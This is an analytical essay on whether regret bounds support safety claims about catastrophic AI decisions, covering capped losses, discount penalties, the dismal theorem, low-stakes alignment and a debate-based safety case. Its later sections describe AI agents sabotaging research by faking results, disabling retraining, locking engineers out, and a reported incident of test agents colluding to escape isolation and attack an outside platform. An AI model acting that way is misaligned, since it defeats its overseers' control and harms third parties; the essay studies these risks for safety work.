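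The mentor also has to be nearly perfect, because regret doesn't count the mentor's own catastrophes. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through a million rounds without one. The learner's regret is at most 0.032, so its guaranteed chance is about 34%. Plaut and colleagues note that subconstant regret becomes trivial if the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero. They recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that people should perhaps avoid applications where no such mentor exists. This advice is sensible, but someone has to establish how safe the mentor is before the guarantee has any value, and by the rule of three that takes millions of trials.

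The result also assumes that the engineer's policy belongs to a class the learner knows. Suppose the engineer sometimes reacts to a sound that all the learner's policies ignore, and so departs from all of them in 1% of rounds. The learner may then make 10,000 mistakes in a million rounds, even if it predicts everything else correctly. When $L=1$, the familiarity check still limits the chance of catastrophe from each mistake to 0.001, but these limits add up to 10, so the bound no longer rules out that catastrophe is certain.

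### Similar inputs with different dangers

The guarantee depends most heavily on the measure of similarity. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk rises abruptly above 3 millimetres, a measure based on size alone violates local generalization, and the learner needs one that treats the two spots as very different. The learner needs exact distances to earlier situations, though it doesn't have to construct the measure itself. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built. A hacker who made a grid's sensors show ordinary readings during an attack would make the situation look familiar.

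The guarantee is weaker when danger changes steeply, even if the distances are correct. If $L$ is 1,000 instead of 1, the bound for the one-feature algorithm takes $10^{18}$ rounds to fall to 3.2%, instead of a million.

Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalization, no learner that asks a sublinear number of questions can succeed in general, even with a very simple class of mentors and random inputs. In their example, the mentor takes one action inside a single hidden interval and another everywhere else, and any other choice is fatal. With a million rounds and 1,000 questions, the example divides the inputs into about 32,000 intervals and picks the special one at random. The learner has at most about a 3% chance of asking a question in that interval. If it doesn't, it is almost certain to make a fatal mistake.

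## Does giving a catastrophe a large finite loss preserve a safety claim?

The figure of a million ordinary losses for a blackout was made up. Anyone applying ordinary regret theory to a dangerous system can always pick such a number, call the losses bounded and quote the standard bound. Whether this preserves a useful safety claim depends on how they use the number. They can divide losses by $M$, cap them at some level or choose $M$ itself. These operations are easy to confuse because each puts losses in a known range.

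### Units, caps and prices

Many papers assume losses between 0 and 1 and correctly add that this loses no generality, since anyone can divide the losses by $M$. Dividing all the company's losses by a million multiplies Hedge's learning rate by a million, so its choices stay the same. The bound falls from 107 million to 107 only because the unit is now a blackout, so it still allows regret equal to 107 blackouts. An average regret of 0.011 a day in these units equals about 10,700 ordinary losses a day.

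Capping replaces every loss above some level $C$ with $C$, which changes the learner's choices. With a cap of 1,000, a local outage with a loss of 1,000 and a national blackout with a loss of 1,000,000 count the same. If the learner has to choose between a 2% chance of the outage and a 1% chance of the blackout, it chooses the blackout risk, because the capped expected losses are 20 and 10. The true expected losses are 20 and 10,000. The regret bound shrinks to about 107,000, but it now applies to capped losses. It still limits how often losses reach the cap, but it doesn't limit how large the true losses are when that happens.

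Choosing $M$ sets a price, namely how many ordinary errors the company would accept to avoid one blackout. This is a judgement about the world, and no theorem in online learning supplies it. (A gambler who cares only about the logarithm of their wealth doesn't need one, since losing everything is then infinitely bad.)

### A price that is too high or too low

Suppose the company decides that no run of ordinary gains may outweigh a blackout. Over 10,000 days it can save at most 10,000 ordinary losses, so $M$ must be at least 10,000. The regret bound for ten models is then

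$$10{,}000\times\sqrt{\frac{10{,}000\times\ln 10}{2}}\approx1.07\text{ million},$$

which is 107 times everything ordinary at stake. A learner that made an ordinary error every day for 27 years would be comfortably within it.

If the company sets $M=10$ instead, the bound is about 1,073, which is a reasonable limit on ordinary losses. But avoiding ten ordinary errors now offsets one blackout. A model that blacks out the country every 20 days and is otherwise perfect has a total loss of 5,000. That is less than the total loss of a model that never causes a blackout but makes an ordinary error on two days out of three.

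The bound is below 10,000 only if $M$ is below about 93, but the company's principle requires $M$ to be at least 10,000, so no value of $M$ satisfies both. The gap widens over a longer run, because the upper limit on $M$ grows like $\sqrt T$ and the required minimum grows like $T$. For a million days, the two values are about 930 and a million.

If the company raises $M$ in step with $T$, average regret no longer has to go to zero. The bound on the average grows like $\sqrt T$, and no algorithm can guarantee that the average vanishes, because a coin flip on the last day gives any learner an expected loss of $M/2$, or half an ordinary loss for every day of the run. Even if one of the ten models is flawless, the best possible guarantee is 1.93 blackouts. With $M = 10{,}000$, that equals 19,300 ordinary losses, nearly twice the most that ordinary losses could total over the run.

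What the company would like to claim is that it expects less than one extra blackout. Let $k$ be the expected number of blackouts beyond those of the best model, and let $S$ be the ordinary losses the learner saves compared with that model. Then

$$k\le\frac{R_T+S}{M}.$$

Even with $S=0$, the claim requires $R_T/M<1$, so regret must be less than the loss assigned to one catastrophe. Raising $M$ doesn't help, because the ratio stays at 107. Lowering $M$ weakens the bound. At $M=10$, the learner might save up to 10,000 ordinary losses, so the formula allows 1,107 extra blackouts. To claim that the chance of an extra blackout is below 1%, the company would have to bring the right-hand side below 0.01. Plaut and colleagues can reach such figures with a mentor because they measure regret directly in the probability of catastrophe, without choosing a value for $M$.

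### Spreading the loss over more rounds

A defender of finite losses can answer that the run just needs to be longer. A loss of 1,000,000 adds 100 to the average loss per round over 10,000 rounds, but only 0.001 over a billion. Liaw and Plaut concede that this applies to their own model, in which losses can be arbitrarily large. A loss of $T$ in one round is irreparable in a run of $T$ rounds, because it alone makes regret linear, but any given loss stops counting as catastrophic if the run is long enough. They suggest modelling catastrophes as states that the learner can't leave, which would be irreparable however long the run.

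The concession matters because $T$ depends partly on how time is divided into rounds. If the company switches from one decision a day to one a second, and still counts an ordinary error as 1, its 10,000 days become 864 million rounds, and the same blackout now adds about 0.001 to the average.

Amortization also assumes that there are later rounds to spread the loss over. If the blackout bankrupts the company on day 100, and each further day would have been worth 1, the company loses 9,900 in a run of 10,000 days and 999,900 in a run of a million. A fixed $M$ of 10,000 is about right for the shorter run but covers only 1% of the loss in the longer one. Because the loss grows with the length of the run, $M$ has to grow like $T$ to represent it correctly, and then the regret bound is no longer sublinear.

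### The price hidden in a discount rate

Reinforcement learning often multiplies a reward that arrives $k$ rounds from now by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. If no reward exceeds 1, the entire future is then worth at most

$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

Unless the designer adds a penalty, an agent whose run ends in catastrophe loses at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds of reward, or 100 rounds for $\gamma=0.99$. A designer may choose $\gamma$ to make training more stable without noticing that it also limits the loss assigned to a catastrophe.

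Suppose a learner with discount factor $\gamma=0.99$ can earn 0.9 a round safely, or 1 a round with probability $p$ of ending the run each time. The safe option has a discounted value of 90. The risky one has a value of $1/(1-\gamma(1-p))$, which exceeds 90 when $p$ is below about 0.11%. A learner that takes a risk of that size every round has an even chance of lasting 617 rounds and about one chance in 75,000 of lasting 10,000.

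An explicit penalty can correct this, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how large it must be. Unsafe states trap the learner and cost it $P$ in every later round. Let ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let an unsafe action lead to the trap within $H$ rounds. At best, that action brings $H$ rounds of full reward before the penalties start, while a safe action is worth at least 0. The safe action is therefore better whenever

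$$P>\gamma^{-H}-1.$$

For $\gamma=0.99$ and a trap ten rounds away, a penalty of 0.11 a round is enough. If the trap is 1,000 rounds away, the penalty must exceed 23,000 a round because discounting shrinks it so much by then. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves a similar result and notes that the threshold grows exponentially when a short-sighted learner faces a slow failure. *ROSARL* (2023) adds that the right penalty depends on the size of the environment, and that too small a penalty can make the unsafe state the optimal destination. For example, if a learner loses 1 a round until it finishes, and a safe finish takes 200 rounds, a penalty of 150 makes ending in disaster the smaller loss.

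These results are the best argument for a finite penalty. *Safe Value Functions* shows that when the penalty is above a threshold, every optimal policy is safe and also solves the original problem with safety as a strict constraint, so the exact penalty no longer matters. But the proof for traps requires an action that is certain to keep the learner safe. If every action carries some risk, the learner must again weigh the penalty against reward. The learner also has an optimal policy only after it has finished learning. Until then, a penalty of 23,000 a round still widens the loss range and weakens the regret bound. A large penalty can be a good way to specify what a learner should aim for, but it gives no basis for a guarantee about what happens during learning.

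### When a cap does no harm

Capping the loss is easier to defend than the example of the outage and the blackout suggests. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a capped objective for a learner that is allowed to cause catastrophes during a test phase, because they happen in a simulation or because human overseers only evaluate its proposed actions. After the test phase, the learner must choose one of $K$ policies to deploy.

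Each policy earns a reward between 0 and $b$ on each input and has some probability of causing a catastrophe there. The designer chooses a risk tolerance $\tau$, and a catastrophe counts as a loss of $1/\tau$, which plays the role of $M$. The obvious method is to try every policy on ordinary inputs and compare average payoffs. To find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability $1-\delta$, a standard algorithm needs a number of trials of order

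$$K\left(b+\frac1\tau\right)^2\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With ten policies, $b=1$, $\tau$ at one in a million, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about $3\times10^{15}$. Taylor's method works like this:

1. Estimate each policy's reward on ordinary inputs.
2. Estimate its risk on inputs drawn from a guess about where its catastrophes lie, such as days with storms.
3. Reweight these results, so that a storm counts less if the guess produces storms more often than the weather does.
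4. Cap each reweighted penalty at $a(b+\varepsilon)$.

Here $a$ measures the quality of the guess, which must give every dangerous input at least $1/a$ of its true share of that policy's catastrophes. The number of trials falls to the order of

$$K\bigl(b+a(b+\varepsilon)\bigr)^2\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $a=10$, this is about 430,000, and $\tau$ has disappeared from the formula.

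The main theorem shows that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best under the capped objective has exactly the same expected payoff under the original one, provided $\varepsilon<1/\tau$ and some policy never causes a catastrophe. To see why, let $r$ be a policy's overall risk. Reweighting keeps each penalty below $ar/\tau$. If $r/\tau$ is at most $b+\varepsilon$, the penalties never reach the cap, so the payoff doesn't change. If $r/\tau$ is larger, the capped penalties still average at least $b+\varepsilon$, so the policy's payoff is at most $-\varepsilon$. The risk-free policy has a payoff of at least 0, so the cap can make the learner indifferent only between policies that it would reject anyway.

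Capping the loss reduces the number of trials needed, but by less than the difference between the two formulas implies. By the rule of three, about 30 million trials without a catastrophe would show that a policy's risk is below $\tau\varepsilon$, or one in ten million. Ten policies would need 300 million trials, which is roughly 700 times the capped figure but far fewer than $3\times10^{15}$.

The method still requires a choice about how much risk of catastrophe to accept. The learner may deploy a policy with a risk of up to about $\tau(b+\varepsilon)$ per decision, here 1.1 in a million. At that limit, the chance of catastrophe over a million decisions is 67%. The guess about where the dangers lie is an even bigger weakness. If the engineers simulate storms but never a cyberattack, no finite $a$ describes their guess, and a policy that fails only under attack passes the test. The learner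 also has to know how often ordinary inputs occur, and failures in the simulation must have no effects outside it.

A sequel drops the separate test phase and lets an opponent choose rewards and risks in every round. The learner picks a policy and either deploys it, which brings the payoff but no information, or checks it, which reveals the reward and the risk but brings no payoff. The penalty for risk is capped at $z$, and the learner checks more often when the risk seems higher. The learner always checks an action with a risk above $z\tau$, so the cap never lowers a penalty that the learner actually incurs. With $z=T^{1/6}$, both the regret and the number of checks are of order $T^{5/6}$ with high probability, and neither depends on $\tau$, which might be as small as $10^{-20}$.

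This is an impressive result for a loss range of $10^{20}$, but it requires giving the learner a lot of information. The learner needs estimates of how often to check each action. These estimates can never be too low, and their sum can be at most a fixed multiple of the ideal total. Each check must also reveal the risk itself, a number like $10^{-20}$, not just whether something went wrong. The constants in the proof are not optimized. With ten policies and 95% confidence, the regret bound is better than never deploying anything only after about 80 million rounds.

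### The dismal theorem

Economists have also argued about large finite losses, mostly over climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asks how much a society should give up today to have one more unit of consumption in the future. The answer depends on how poor the future society might be. In a standard utility function with a risk aversion of 2, an extra euro is worth 10,000 times as much to a society that has lost 99% of its consumption as to one that has lost none.

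If the logarithm of future consumption has a normal distribution with a known spread, the average value of an extra euro is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, whose tails shrink only as a power of the size of the fall in log consumption. The value of an extra euro grows exponentially with that fall, and an exponential eventually grows faster than any power, so the average is infinite however many observations there are. This is Weitzman's "dismal theorem". It holds even if the original distribution has a limited range, as long as its scale is unknown, which is much like the problem of a learner that doesn't know $M$.

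To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a price. His parameter $\lambda$ is modelled on the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money against small risks of death, but it applies to civilisation as a whole. A society with $\lambda=100$ would want about 1% more consumption to accept a 0.01% chance of its own end. For a risk aversion of 2, this puts a floor under consumption at

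$$D=\frac{1}{1+\lambda},$$

or about 1% of today's level for $\lambda=100$ and 0.1% for $\lambda=1{,}000$. A tenfold increase in $\lambda$ makes an extra euro at the floor a hundred times as valuable. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, so does the amount that society should give up.

Weitzman acknowledges that bounding utility or cutting off the tail removes the infinity, but he says this "does not eliminate the underlying problem", because the answer then depends on the chosen bound. He accepts a cutoff only if people have strong prior knowledge that total damage is limited. Enough data make the extreme tail negligible for any fixed $\lambda$, but a large enough $\lambda$ makes the tail dominate for any fixed amount of data. The conclusion of the amortization argument also depends on which quantity one fixes first. A long enough run dilutes a catastrophe of any fixed size, but if the length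 of the run is fixed first, a large enough catastrophe dominates it.

### Is anything infinitely bad?

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem's conditions are too limited to cover a wide range of uncertain situations. He developed the point in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) with a simpler model, in which the probability density of very low consumption $c$ is proportional to $c^k$. Expected utility is finite if risk aversion is below $k+2$. Fat tails therefore produce an infinite loss only if they are fat relative to people's aversion to risk and utility falls without limit as consumption goes to zero.

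Nordhaus finds that last condition unrealistic. Suppose a killer asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost 10 trillion dollars. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay even when the probability of impact is $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. He proposes treating zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, just as health economists assign a finite value to a statistical life.

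This is a strong argument against an infinite loss. A learner with an infinite $M$ has the same trouble, because if every action has some tiny chance of causing a catastrophe, all of them have infinite expected loss and it can't rank them. A finite loss can also have a sensible basis. Weitzman's rough figure for the value of a statistical life is a hundred times annual consumption per head. If that consumption is 30,000 euros, a blackout that kills 300 people costs 900 million euros, and if an ordinary forecasting error costs 900 euros, $M$ is a million. The company can use this number to decide how much to spend on reserve power, but it doesn't measure how large the risk is, which is what a safety claim is about.

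Nordhaus also observes that the dismal theorem contains no policies. If the worst asteroids would destroy the Earth whatever anyone did, they make expected utility terrible under every policy but don't affect which one to choose. Regret likewise leaves out disasters that every policy shares.

On the evidence, Nordhaus argues that data on past climates put a secure, though high, upper limit on how strongly temperature responds to greenhouse gases, and that past collapses in consumption don't have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply. The argument from consumption is weak here, because a record of collapses that societies survived can't include the end of a civilisation. Weitzman had already answered the argument from temperature in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Even if temperature has an upper limit, he writes, the only effective limit on the loss of welfare is something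 like the value of civilisation. He also points out that all of Nordhaus's own climate models use the utility function Nordhaus criticises, and that plausible changes to how those models treat damage at high temperatures lead to much stricter limits on emissions.

Bounding utility also brings back the problem with caps. Suppose one future has a 0.1% chance of a collapse in which an extra euro is worth a million times its present value, and another has a 5% chance of a recession in which it is worth 50 times its present value. These risks contribute 1,000 and 2.5 to the average. With a cap of 100, they contribute 0.1 and 2.5, so society would now pay more to prepare for the recession. The ranking therefore depends on the level of the cap, which nothing in the data determines.

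In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. His distinction between strong and weak tail dominance helps explain why the dispute over infinity matters less than it seems. Under strong dominance, the best policy keeps changing as analysts include rarer events, while under weak dominance it converges, but the tail still strongly influences which policy is best. Quiggin (2017) found weak dominance in climate change. Even after he excluded fat tails, unlimited losses and all events with a probability of 1% or less, most of the social cost of carbon dioxide emissions came from the upper tail of climate sensitivity.

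## When is it reasonable to assume that no single AI decision is catastrophic?

A developer can try to use an AI system only where no single decision can cause a catastrophe, instead of choosing how large a loss to assign to one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called such settings "low-stakes" in 2021. In a low-stakes setting, people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, but they do care about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Christiano was openly stating the bounded-loss assumption as a condition on the world. He did not claim that it usually holds. He wanted to work on finding a good training objective first and leave preventing catastrophes for later.

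### The target

In round $t$, the system receives an input and produces an output $y_t$. Christiano defines $U_t(y)$ as the expected utility if the system outputs $y$ now and behaves as an aligned system would in every later round. (An aligned system is one that does what people want from it.) Two numbers then describe the setting:

- $\rho$ (rho) is the largest possible difference in $U_t$ between two outputs. It plays the role of $M$.
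- $k$ is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. The decision in round $t+k$ is the first that can benefit from training on round $t$.

The target is a total utility within order $\rho k\sqrt T$ of what an aligned system would achieve.

Unlike ordinary regret, this definition includes the lasting effects of a mistake. If a decision leads to a state from which even an aligned system could not recover, the whole loss counts towards $\rho$. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, $\rho$ is about as large as $T$, so the target is useless there.

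Let $y_t^*$ be the aligned system's output in round $t$. The shortfall in utility over the whole run is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\bigr).$$

This works because $U_t(y_t)$ equals $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$. Both describe a system that has behaved as it did up to round $t$ and is aligned from then on, so the intermediate terms cancel. Each round adds at most $\rho$ to the sum, which makes this an ordinary online learning problem. For convex losses and a fixed comparator, gradient descent has regret of order $\sqrt T$, whatever the inputs.

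So nobody has to predict how the inputs will change. If electric cars change the demand for power, a system that runs the grid will make some bad decisions, train on them and recover. In the meantime, $\rho$ and $k$ limit the damage.

For convex losses, simply having $k$ learners take turns does even better than the target. Each learner gets its feedback before it has to decide again. Each faces $T/k$ rounds and has regret of order $\rho\sqrt{T/k}$, so the total regret is of order $\rho\sqrt{kT}$.

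Training a neural network is not a convex problem, however, and Christiano has no proof for that case. He argues that failing to find the best network hurts aligned and unaligned systems alike, so regret should be measured against the best model that training can find. One commenter objected that without the AI system, people might have used something better than that model, such as human judgement.

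True utilities are also impossible to observe. Whether a new power line was a good idea may depend on facts that emerge years later. Christiano therefore asks only for a system that does as well as an aligned one in subjective expectation, that is, by the best judgement available at the time. Evaluating decisions this way takes effort, and if people evaluate only a random 1% of them, the regret bound becomes 100 times larger.

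### How small $\rho$ and $k$ have to be

Suppose the electricity company lets an AI system run its grid, and each good decision is worth 1. Over $T$ decisions the total value at stake is $T$. Ignoring constants, as the table does, the bound is therefore informative only if $\rho k\sqrt T$ is below $T$, or $T>(\rho k)^2$. At one decision a minute, a million decisions take about two years.

| Largest loss $\rho$ | Delay $k$ | Bound for a million decisions | Time until the bound is below the total value |
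|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100,000 | 1 week |
| 10 | 100 | 1 million | 1.9 years |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 million | 190 years |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 billion | 19 billion years |

The sharper formula $\rho\sqrt{kT}$ reduces the last figure to 190 million years, which is no more useful.

The company can lower $\rho$ by limiting what one action can do. If the system may switch off only one line at a time, and the grid can run without any one line, a single bad decision causes little harm. The company can also hold large changes for a day so that engineers have time to cancel them. Reversible actions also help, because they limit the harm from a mistake to the damage done before someone undoes it and the work of undoing it.

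Retraining more often lowers $k$, and so does making fewer decisions between updates. With nightly retraining, one system has a $k$ of 1,440. A thousand copies that share the same nightly update have a combined $k$ of 1.44 million, even though each copy makes decisions no faster than the single system.

### Small steps and points of no return

Christiano himself points out that low stakes don't make a system safe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the system is doing, those steps can still add up to serious harm. The regret bound covers this harm only if the training signal counts each step as a mistake.

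A long series of steps can also include one with very high stakes. Suppose a system needs 100 steps to lock the engineers out of the grid's controls. After 99 of them, an aligned system could still reverse everything, so by Christiano's definition those steps lose almost no value. The last step loses the whole value of the grid, although it may look just like the others. Requiring many steps for a disaster therefore isn't enough to make $\rho$ small. The company also has to make sure that the system can't get within one step of a disaster, or that someone would stop it there.

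The most troublesome failure is one that stops the retraining, because $k$ then becomes infinite and the argument no longer applies. Christiano's definition rules this out by assuming that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources. In a discussion with other researchers, he described the harder problem as a model that fails by deciding to dismantle the mechanism meant to correct it. He hoped that developers could train models to keep a very wide margin around any irreversible action. A regret bound doesn't guarantee such a margin, so that would need a separate guarantee.

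An online guarantee limits how badly a system can perform on average over a sequence of decisions, provided it keeps training on them. Christiano wrote that if a developer stops training a system when it is deployed, it could do arbitrarily badly until new data correct it, and that for catastrophic failures the correction generally comes too late.

Another participant in the discussion suggested that the system might incur most of the regret its bound allows during training. If the bound is 100,000 and regret in training comes close to that, little is left for later. Christiano replied that this is "extremely infeasible", because developers don't know the exact bound and would have to find every possible mistake. He agreed that the remaining regret could occur at any time after deployment. If 1,000 units remain, the system could give 1,000 wrong answers in a row without violating the bound.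 He proposed repeating the task 1,001 times, which makes sense for a laboratory test but not for an action that can black out a country.

### A safety case with room for errors

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) builds on Christiano's setting. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. The one in this paper concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works for a fixed period such as 12 hours and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

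The agent learns through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a model that imitates human judgement rewards the winner. If the method works, honesty is the best strategy, because the opponent can expose a false claim. Debates continue during deployment to evaluate every action, and the agent retrains every $k$ steps.

Buhl and colleagues expect debate to leave some errors. They argue that training can bring the error rate down to some $\varepsilon'$ and that retraining can keep it below a slightly higher $\varepsilon$ during deployment. They then treat the remaining errors as if a highly competent saboteur had chosen them. The setting is safe enough if effective sabotage takes at least $Z$ bad actions and the agent can't take that many in one run.

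For example, suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and $Z=100$. The agent then takes ten bad actions per run on average, well below 100. But errors can cluster. An average rate of 0.1% over 1,000 runs allows one run in which every action is bad. The limit therefore has to hold within each run, and retraining can't enforce that if $k$ is above 100, because the agent could finish the sabotage before its first update.

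Buhl and colleagues also give a version in terms of regret, with a bound of order

$$\rho k\sqrt T+\rho\varepsilon' T.$$

The second term comes from errors that the training signal doesn't catch, and it grows linearly with the number of decisions. With $\rho=1$, $k=100$ and $\varepsilon'=1\%$, the two terms are equal at 100 million decisions. After that the second is larger, and the bound on average regret never falls below 0.01 per decision. This minimum is acceptable for $\rho=1$, but for $\rho=1{,}000{,}000$ it is 10,000 per decision. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes a similar objection to near-perfect alignment, and adds that a system that can copy itself may spread a single failure to many others.

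The sketch lists several ways its low-stakes claim could fail. The agent might interfere with the resets, disable online training, or spread subtle sabotage over many runs. Online training might also make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to do serious harm. The retraining that keeps errors rare would then also raise $\rho$. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) likewise calls for safety cases that consider a system's capabilities throughout its life.

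Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques are enough to turn their sketch into a strong alignment argument, and they expect the low-stakes claim to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. One of their ideas for such systems is to apply the training to proposed actions before the agent carries them out. This resembles asking a mentor first, but they say it would only partly solve the problem.

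Later work on debate has improved other parts of the argument. The sketch relies on a protocol with average-case guarantees, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents one with worst-case guarantees. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that the number of mistakes a debate protocol makes is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. This bound limits the number of mistakes but not the harm each one does, so a developer would still need a small $\rho$.

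Three of the four people who wrote the sketch have since written about a case where $\rho$ may be large, in which AI agents research how to align their own successors (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*). A paper with a false conclusion hurts nobody while it sits in a sealed datacentre, but a company might rely on it to judge that the next system is safe. According to Bowkis and colleagues, the company could then deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error, whereas in most other fields later experience would have corrected it in time.

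They also warn that AI-generated research may contain more correlated errors, because the agents share weights, data and training processes. Correlated errors would weaken the sketch's final safeguard, which accepts a paper only if it passes $n$ separate debates. If each debate misses 10% of false papers, three independent debates would all miss only 0.1% of them, but three debates that fail on the same papers would still miss 10%.

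### When isolation fails

An AI agent tested in isolation may not have a very small $\rho$, because it can do worse than fail or cheat if the isolation fails. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

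An estimate of $\rho$ based on the intended isolation would have been too low. Counting each agent's bad actions separately would also have been misleading, because 700 cooperating agents can complete an attack that takes 100 bad actions even if most of the agents take none.

The response time affects $k$. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that the attack took place between 11 and 13 July and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. At one action a minute, 700 agents would take about eight million actions in the eight days between the start of the attack and its detection. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack*.

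This was one incident, and it wasn't a catastrophe. OpenAI stressed that the test conditions differed from its normal production environment, and METR had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of its analysis. The incident doesn't show how often isolation fails, and it didn't test the debate sketch, whose datacentre is supposed to have no outside connection. But OpenAI had also meant to cut its agents off from the internet, so a safety case can't treat the intention to isolate agents as a fact about $\rho$.

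Even a small chance that $\rho$ is very large can dominate the expected bound. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that the largest loss is 1, but there is a 1% chance that it is 1,000,000. The average value of $\rho$ is then about 10,000. For $k=100$ and a million decisions, the expected bound is a billion, which is a thousand times the total value at stake. To keep the average near 1, the engineers would have to reduce the chance that they are wrong to about one in a million.

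Engineers can most easily justify assuming that no single decision is catastrophic when losses are limited by something the AI system can't change. A trading program that can't borrow, for instance, can lose no more than the money in its account. When the limit depends on software that is supposed to contain the system, engineers also have to show that the system can't get around it, which is harder to show for a more capable system.
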